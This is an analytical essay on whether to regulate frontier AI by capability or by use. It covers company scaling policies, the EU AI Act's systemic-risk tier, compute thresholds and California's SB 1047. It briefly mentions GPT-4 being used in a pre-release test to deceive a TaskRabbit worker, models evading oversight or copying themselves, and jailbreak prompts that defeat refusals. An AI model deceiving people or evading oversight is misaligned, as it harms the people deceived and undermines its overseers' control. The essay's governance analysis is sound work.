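Models can also spread beyond their developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT. Thieves could also take a model before its developer released it.

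These examples show that models spread quickly, but not that dangerous models had spread. Anderljung and his co-authors said that their examples were not necessarily typical, and that the foundation models then in use did not appear to have the severe capabilities that worried them. Their argument was about the next generations of models, so they defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. This would let the rules apply before anyone had confirmed the danger.

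Together, the three problems undermine a rule that depends on identifying the user. A regulator that can inspect hospitals, banks and police forces cannot easily inspect a criminal group that has downloaded a model, and it may not know in advance which of the model's abilities the group will find useful.

The definition covers only foundation models, so it leaves out specialised models, even very dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and his co-authors thought targeted laws would suit such systems better, because someone who builds a narrow tool for finding poisons would find it hard to deny having foreseen the harm. Their category therefore depends on how general a model is, though not on how people use it.

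### What defenders of use-based rules reject

Within days, the software developer Jeremy Howard (2023) replied to *Frontier AI Regulation* with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which rejected the premise that a model can be dangerous in itself. He wrote that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and cannot cause harm until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications, as the EU proposed, and to require people to disclose any plan to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

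Howard is right that harm requires use, but the first user may be the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside group called ARC tested whether the model could operate independently. As Shevlane and colleagues note, the testers used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Howard later observed in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that a company can deploy a model internally. The EU's research exclusion keeps much of that activity outside the Act. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, adds that regulators of downstream applications have too little access to the underlying model to judge its safety.

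Howard also doubted that governments could stop models from spreading. Thieves can copy weights, and volunteers can pool their home computers to train a model. He feared that trying to control models would leave the most powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and anyone willing to steal it. He thought it would be easier to protect the things an attacker needs, such as chemical laboratories or machines that print DNA. This argument is strong when every path to a harm passes through a few places that officials can guard, but weaker for cyberattacks, where the potential targets include most of the world's computers.

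The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends largely on context that a model does not have. For example, a phishing email may only remind someone of a deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They likewise argued that most of the questions someone planning a biological attack would ask concern ordinary biology, and that the real obstacles are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result, rather than finding information.

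This argument counts mainly against relying on a model's refusals, and much less against sorting models by ability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted outside testers to find out what the latest models enable attackers to do, as an early warning for defenders, and that requires measuring capabilities. Their claim about biological weapons was an estimate of how much models helped in early 2024, and better models could make it obsolete. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

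The two camps also disagree about whether training will remain expensive, but they agree about what would follow if it did not. *Frontier AI Regulation* assumes that highly capable models will remain expensive to train, leaving regulators only a handful of developers to watch. The paper says that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate use and defend against dangerous uses.

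Capability rules also face an objection. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that placing duties only on the creators of general-purpose technology risks giving a "free pass" to specialists who build harmful products on top of it. A recruitment company with a biased ranking tool would be one such specialist. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe the division between use and capability in engineering terms. Safety engineers traditionally work "downstream", assessing a self-driving car, for example, against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. Researchers on frontier models work "upstream", assessing what a model could do in any setting.

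### Five steps from a harm to a safeguard

To classify a model by capability, a developer or regulator describes a path to harm, identifies the ability it requires, sets a threshold for that ability, tests whether the model reaches it, and ties safeguards to the result. The best-known example is weapons uplift.

The path to harm, often called a threat model, specifies who does what and where that person would currently fail. Suppose someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology wants to start an epidemic. He has to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, produce the pathogen and release it. If the information is already online and he would get stuck in the laboratory, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, a model that only finds articles for him does not remove the main obstacle.

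Given that obstacle, the ability to look for is guiding an inexperienced person through practical work and helping them recover from mistakes. The nearest entry on the list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* is weapons acquisition, which includes giving actionable instructions for building a biological weapon. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, such as scientific knowledge and long-horizon planning. They also noted that attackers need not get every ability from the model, because they may have some themselves or hire people who do.

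The threshold is the point at which a model has too much of the ability. For this path, a model might cross it by substantially raising the chance that a person with basic training produces a known pathogen, compared with textbooks and the internet alone. A model could be useless to a beginner but help an expert make something worse than any known pathogen. A threshold based on novices would not cover that model, so a developer may need a separate threshold for experts.

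Testing can start with exam questions, but a controlled trial measures uplift more directly. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial with 100 people, half of them biology experts and half students. Some had only the internet, and the others also had GPT-4. The GPT-4 group gave slightly more accurate answers about the steps of creating a biological threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor praised the comparison with people who had only the internet, but criticised the test for covering only the search for information, when an attacker also needs a laboratory, equipment and reagents. In terms of the five steps, the ability OpenAI tested may not have been the obstacle. A good test also has to bring out abilities that a model does not show at once, for instance by trying different prompts or training it further on relevant data, and it is unclear how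 far anyone can trust a negative result.

Safeguards come last. *Frontier AI Regulation* illustrates how they might increase with the danger, using biology for its examples.

| Assessed risk | Example | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No additional restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person does, without new insights | Close monitoring, perhaps for a year, and limits on passing the model to high-risk parties |
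| Some severe risks and some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks, limits on further training by customers, banned applications, strict monitoring |
| Severe risks | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | No release, protection against theft, possibly deletion |

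The model in the weapons example would probably belong in the third row. Its developer might require identity checks for detailed laboratory questions and guard the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the model's refusals. The developer would also have to repeat the assessment after release. The paper suggests a lighter version every three months or so, in case users have found new ways to draw out dangerous abilities.

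### The first company policies

Anthropic turned this method into company policy on 19 September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy dealt only with catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that such risks could come from people who deliberately misuse a model, for example to create biological weapons, or from models that act autonomously against their designers' intentions.

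Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were too unreliable to be useful, or that offered little more than a search engine. Anthropic placed its own models in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

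Each level had its own safeguards. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security strong enough to make theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely. It would also not release the model if expert testers could still get meaningful help from it in causing a catastrophe. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would pause training or delay release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

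OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI would score a model as low, medium, high or critical in each. For CBRN threats, a model would score medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, high if it gave such help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course, and critical if it could give such help to anyone.

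OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if every one was high or lower. The two companies would therefore have treated the weapons example somewhat differently. Anthropic would have put the model in ASL-3 because of what it could do, and then applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI would have given it a high score at first, but could have lowered the score to medium and released the model once its safeguards worked well enough. The outcomes might be similar in practice, but OpenAI's final score depends on the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, so it becomes wrong as soon as users find a way around the safeguards.

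Both companies have since replaced these documents. Anthropic's October 2024 version was more explicit about thresholds, tying ASL-3 to abilities such as helping with CBRN weapons or doing research and development autonomously, according to the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

### The US definition and the Seoul commitments

The US government adopted a capability category between the two company announcements. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and applies to a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or somebody could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security,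 the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The list closely resembles the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has the same three examples and adds personalised disinformation. A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from exploiting the dangerous ability. In this respect the definition was closer to Anthropic's levels than to OpenAI's final scores.

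The order imposed modest duties on companies developing such models. They had to tell the government about their training activities, security measures and safety test results, but the order did not require a licence or forbid a release. It initially used a compute threshold to decide who had to report, so in practice a company could have learned whether it was covered without waiting for test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Position* (2025), a paper proposing a different kind of regulation, lists it among several safety measures that critics defeated.

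Company policies then became the subject of an international pledge on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not keep a model's risks below them, they would not develop or deploy it at all. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that severe risks could arise from a model's ability to help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from its ability or tendency to evade human oversight.

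The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and what they measured. A company could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people would use the model, or some combination of these. Many leading developers later published frameworks under the commitments, but the thresholds in two frameworks might measure different things.

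### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A month after Seoul, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out the choice more clearly in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For example, the threshold might be that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

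Other industries have long used risk thresholds. US aviation guidance treats a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system as acceptable only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. For nuclear reactors, US regulators use a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. These figures rest on decades of operating data and on machines whose parts engineers can test separately, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics.

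The following example shows how the two kinds of threshold can disagree. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that 10 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. With a certain model's full help the chance rises to 2.1%, an increase of 2 percentage points. The number of additional successful attacks expected each year is then

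*people who try × share who get the model's help × increase in their chance of success*.

If a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the same model has very different effects depending on who can use it and how.

| Access and safeguards (invented) | Share who get help | Additional attacks per year | Additional expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 90% | 0.18 | 180 |
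| Public chatbot with refusals and monitoring | 5% | 0.01 | 10 |
| Approved laboratories only | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

If the capability threshold is an increase of 1 percentage point, the model exceeds it in every row, because its ability is the same throughout. But if the risk threshold is 0.02 additional attacks a year, or one every 50 years, only the downloadable version is unacceptable. A change outside the model can also reverse the result. If someone publishes a prompt that defeats the chatbot's refusals and half of the attackers use it, the figure in the second row rises to 0.1 attacks a year, five times the risk threshold.

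The calculation also shows why risk thresholds are hard to apply. If 100 people try each year instead of 10, the chatbot exceeds the limit even with its safeguards working. A developer can test how much its model helps an attacker, but has little way of knowing how many people will try. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered risk thresholds more principled, but because of this difficulty they advised companies to use them to help set capability thresholds, and then to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

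In the invented example, this means working backwards from the limit of 0.02 attacks a year. With 10 attackers, of whom 5% get past the chatbot's safeguards, the model could raise their chance of success by up to 4 percentage points without exceeding the limit. If anyone can download the weights, it could add at most about 0.2 points. A capability threshold derived this way depends on assumptions about access and safeguards, so a company that changes its release plans should recalculate the threshold.

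### The Oxford meeting on risk tiers

The differences between company frameworks led the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to bring together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025) reported the conclusions. It used "risk tier", as distinct from "use-case tier", to mean a category based on expected harm, with the responses fixed in advance.

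The main argument for standardising them was that society bears the combined risk from all developers. Existing assessments covered one company at a time, and incompatible categories made it hard to add up the total risk or see which systems contributed most to it. The participants did not produce a finished standard, but they proposed an order of preference for defining the tiers. Risk managers should estimate likelihood and severity in numbers where they can, and cybersecurity is a promising area for this because organisations already record many attacks. If the numbers would be too uncertain, risk managers should use a set of representative scenarios, and fall back on capability tiers only if scenarios are impossible too.

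This ranking puts capability thresholds last, whereas *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommended relying on them for most decisions. The two positions are closer than the ranking suggests, because the Oxford memo describes what a mature standard should aim for. Caputo and colleagues still expected capability tests to remain the baseline for assessing risk. They wanted to add information about the people who might misuse a model and the defences those people would face. They thought governments were better placed than AI companies to supply some of this, such as estimates of what malicious groups can do.

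They also wanted developers to classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release, and to leave a larger margin for error when the danger is greater. They considered two approaches to safeguards. A regulator could let companies choose any measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which would encourage them to find cheaper and better ones. Or it could require specific measures for each tier, which may be wiser while the science is immature or if the regulator does not trust companies to weigh safety against cost. They wanted benefits to count eventually, but thought nobody could yet measure them well enough to weigh them against the harms.

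The memo's firmest position concerns safeguards that attackers can remove or bypass, as they could with existing safeguards in mid-2025. Even with such safeguards, an extremely capable system might belong in the unacceptable tier, and its developer should not deploy it until the safeguards are stronger. The memo says that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, but in the absence of regulation, companies were deciding for themselves.

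## Two schemes in one EU law, and a dispute in California, late 2023 to 2024

EU legislators agreed to put a capability category into law less than three months after Anthropic published its first safety levels. Parliament and the Council informally agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament formally endorsed it on 13 March 2024, and the Council did so on 21 May. They kept the list of sensitive uses and added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. A few weeks before the agreement, three of the largest member states had tried to keep those duties out of the Act.

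### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

Spain chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2023. The negotiators at first made progress on a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Members of Parliament walked out of a meeting with the member states over the deadlock on foundation models, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023).

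Italy, France and Germany wrote in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in applications. They were willing to regulate general-purpose AI systems, the finished tools that people can put to specific uses, but not the foundation models inside them.

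They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards. Nobody would face penalties at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem.

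The three governments also opposed two tiers of foundation models. According to Euronews, they feared that if the code bound only the major providers, most of them American, customers would trust the smaller European ones less. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications instead of technology to compete at the highest level. These arguments concern competition and don't address whether the most powerful models are more dangerous than the rest.

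The joint paper's remedy also fits poorly with its premise that the risk lies in applications. If all the risk lay there, a developer would have no reason to red-team a model before anyone had chosen an application for it. The governments wanted model cards partly because companies that build on a model need information that only its developer has. So they accepted that developers should test and describe their models. They disagreed with Parliament mainly about whether the law should require this and what the penalties should be.

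Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* described the position as a U-turn and said that a compromise based on tiers was becoming less likely. The Commission then proposed a weaker text that kept the tiers, and negotiators used it as the basis for further talks. The final Act has two tiers of models, with binding duties in both. It kept a smaller role for the idea of a code, in the form of an official code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

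### Which models the EU rules cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under Chapter V of the Act, mostly about transparency and copyright. These include keeping technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

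*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the Act's definition of systemic risk into three elements. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that companies build on it.

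A recital to the Act gives examples of systemic risks, including models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help attackers find and exploit software vulnerabilities, interfere with critical infrastructure, or copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions discrimination and disinformation. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and found a wider range of risks, in 13 categories from environmental damage and economic disruption to loss of control. It recorded what researchers had called systemic without judging how plausible each risk was. The Act's definition is narrower than this literature because it requires a link to the most advanced capabilities.

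The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk class. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which assessors establish with technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. *Recital 112*, reproduced by Hannes Snellman, explains that a provider may know early because developers plan large training runs carefully and allocate the computing resources in advance.

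The other way is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Kierans and colleagues list most of them, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions end users and access to tools.

| What the criteria measure | Criteria |
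|---|---|
| Resources used in training | Number of parameters; quality or size of the data set; amount of computation |
| Abilities | Types of input and output, such as text or images; benchmark results; number of tasks without additional training; capacity to learn new tasks; autonomy and scalability; access to tools |
| Reach | Impact on the EU market, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU; number of registered end users |

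The criteria for reach add an element of use to a scheme based on capability. They measure how many people and companies use a model, though not what they use it for. Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about market impact, but the Commission still has to make an overall assessment to decide whether the model belongs in the class.

Article 55 gives a provider of a model with systemic risk four additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises. The systemic risks expressly include those that stem from a model's development, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers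 of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Unlike the first company policies, Article 55 sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop training.

The two schemes can apply to the same product. If the CV-ranking tool runs on a model above the compute threshold, the model's developer has the duties in Article 55, and the company that sells the tool must separately meet the requirements for high-risk systems. If that company switched to a small model, its duties would stay the same, but the small model's developer would have only the ordinary duties of Chapter V.

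### Is high capability enough?

Legal scholars and standards researchers disagree about whether advanced capabilities are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) take any one of the conditions for classification to be sufficient. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats either route into the class as sufficient.

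Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording of Article 51 seems to support this reading. They argue, however, that under the Act as a whole, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and the model must also pose a systemic risk as separately defined. Otherwise, the class would include any model among the most advanced, even one with near-perfect guardrails that left it posing no such risk.

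The wording favours the inclusive reading, because under Article 51 a model "shall be classified" if it meets "any" of the conditions. But as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. Such an argument would be pointless if capability always determined the classification. The provisions fit together best if high capability puts a model in the class and the provider then has to argue that it doesn't belong there.

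The dispute is therefore largely about the burden of proof, which matters a great deal when nobody has good data on the harm. If the Commission had to prove that a model posed a systemic risk, it might have to wait for an incident. Putting the burden on the provider keeps the model under supervision while the risk is uncertain. The example of near-perfect guardrails also has a weakness, because a thief who copies the model's weights may be able to remove its guardrails. Even a well-guarded model therefore needs protection against theft, which is one of the duties in Article 55.

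Another difficulty is the requirement that a risk be *specific* to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations:

- The whole category of risk must be new. Almost nothing would then qualify, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if those models gave attackers much more uplift than older ones.
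- The risk must come from any ability that advanced models have, including ordinary text generation. This would bring in false statements and large-scale discrimination.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the one about risk levels prevails, partly because the Act identifies these capabilities by compute and advanced benchmark results. Under that definition, a risk that is about the same in old and new models does not count as systemic, however large it is. A model can also leave the class of most advanced models when competitors overtake it, even if it remains as dangerous and as widely used as before.

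The same problem affects the criteria for reach. A modest language model might rank CVs for 12,000 European employers and consistently give older applicants lower scores. The phrase "an impact equivalent" seems to let the Commission designate the model because so many companies depend on it, but the definition of systemic risk seems to rule this out because a much simpler model could produce the same bias. The list of high-risk uses covers each employer's tool, but neither scheme clearly requires anyone to assess the combined effect of 12,000 tools with the same fault.

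Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk by the scale and nature of the harm, and separately say openly which models carry the extra duties. Lawmakers might choose those models by compute, benchmark score, release date or company size, for reasons such as sparing small firms or giving everyone a clear rule. This would stop a practical cut-off from looking like a finding that all other models are safe, though regulators would still cover the same models today.

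### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers use compute because developers can estimate it before they train a model, and because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Anyone can roughly estimate a typical language model's training compute from its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data.

When a model processes a token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, it then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore

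*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order and later in South Korean rules. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

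| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

The last row shows how a compute threshold can miss a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, after training with less than a tenth of the compute. The EU's presumption covers Meta's model but, on this estimate, not DeepSeek's. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek's model under Annex XIII, but it would have to make and defend that decision.

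The difference in cost is just as large. Meta reported about 31 million hours of processor time for its model, and DeepSeek about 2.8 million hours on a slightly different chip. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, this comes to roughly $62 million for Meta and $5.6 million for DeepSeek. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or failed runs, so developing such a model from scratch costs considerably more.

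Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimated in 2025 that developers had trained more than 30 models with over 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first, in 2023, and in 2024 developers announced about two a month. Epoch estimated that training a model at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars. In 2024, its researchers estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

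If the eight-month estimate holds, the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of eight in two years. An ability that first required 10^25 FLOP would then require about 1.3 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The factor would be about 3 at the slowest rate in Epoch's range and about 28 at the fastest. A fixed number will therefore probably become outdated, but a regulator cannot know how quickly.

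As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. Better methods also let capable models stay below it. The Commission could not solve both problems by changing the figure, because raising it to focus on the leading models would exclude more of the efficient ones, while lowering it to include those would cover more ordinary models.

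The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial figure and adds that the Commission could introduce further thresholds alongside it. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

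There is a good case for keeping such a threshold despite these faults. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was the best available way to decide which models deserved a closer look, provided that regulators did not use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer can calculate compute without arguing about what counts as dangerous, and small companies can easily see that they are exempt. Benchmarks measure something closer to what regulators care about, but a developer has to train a model before running them and may want a low score.

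The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in the same year that the relationship between compute and harm was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support the thresholds that governments had chosen. Hacker and colleagues add that a compute rule may overlook a small system embedded in critical infrastructure while covering a huge model that hardly anyone uses. Training compute also excludes the computation a model performs while answering. Some newer models gain much of their ability by working through a problem at length, so two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ considerably in ability.

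Those criticisms are most serious for a rule that treats a model below the threshold as safe. Crossing the EU threshold mainly obliges a provider to test its model and manage what it finds, so a harmless model above the threshold leads only to some unnecessary work. If a dangerous model stays below it, nobody may have a legal duty to test it. This is a reason to set the figure fairly low and let providers contest the classification, as the EU does, and to give regulators another way to designate models that the figure misses.

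### SB 1047 and Governor Newsom's veto

In August 2024, California's legislature passed its own bill based on capability and compute. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February. It would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Some modified versions of such models would also have been covered if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

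Llama 3.1 405B would have been outside the bill on both counts, since its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations and would have cost perhaps $62 million in rented computing power. The cost condition protected small companies but made the problem of falling prices worse, because the law would no longer cover a dangerous model once training it became cheap enough, even if the training exceeded 10^26 operations.

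The bill defined the harms it aimed to prevent separately from the models it covered. A "critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm. Harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere did not count.

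Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would also have needed yearly outside audits, and the state's attorney general could have sued over violations.

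The bill divided AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, supported it, while Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. OpenAI also opposed it and wanted federal rules instead. After late amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

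Newsom's objection about high-risk environments supports a rule based on use, while his objection about small models supports a better measure of capability. The point about small models is sound, as DeepSeek-V3 suggested three months later. Looking at where a company deploys a system would not help a regulator find a small model that can design a pathogen. The regulator would have to test what the model can do.

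A rule about high-risk environments would also miss much of what SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone at home may ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, with no sensitive data or official decision involved. A list of settings such as hospitals, courts and power stations would not cover that conversation. It would cover an AI system that controls a power station, where the harm could also be severe and the model might fall below SB 1047's thresholds. Each approach would have covered dangers that the other missed, and Newsom did not show in his message that a rule based on settings could replace the bill.

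Newsom's complaint about basic functions is partly fair. A company that used a covered model only to summarise emails would probably have paid some of the developer's compliance costs through higher prices. But the bill placed most of its duties on the developer, who would have had to meet them for the model as a whole, not for each function. The bill would not have required the company to assess the risks of summarising emails. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on transparency and also defines its models by compute.

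### Regulating uses instead of models

In California, as in Brussels, opponents of model rules argued that a technology with many uses should not be regulated as though it had only harmful ones. Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot make all of these safe, and a rule that held it responsible for the bomb would also make harmless products such as blenders more expensive.

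The full argument has three parts. Harm occurs when someone uses a model in a particular setting, and the user or the application's seller knows that setting better than the model's developer does. Many settings already have a regulator, such as an aviation authority or a financial supervisor, that has experience with the relevant harms. Duties on developers may also discourage them from sharing models openly, including with people who would use them well.

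Supporters of model rules reply that criminals ignore duties placed on users. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and someone willing to commit it will not be deterred by a requirement to register a high-risk use or write an impact assessment. The developer is usually a known company with an address and assets, and it can test the model, refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and guard the weights.

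Four examples show how far each argument holds. The first, an employer using a language model to rank job applicants, supports regulating uses. The employer wants to stay in business, knows what job it is filling, and can check whether the tool rejects qualified disabled people, so a duty on the employer or the tool's seller is useful. The model's developer could reduce some bias in advance, but it could not know what a fair ranking looks like for every vacancy.

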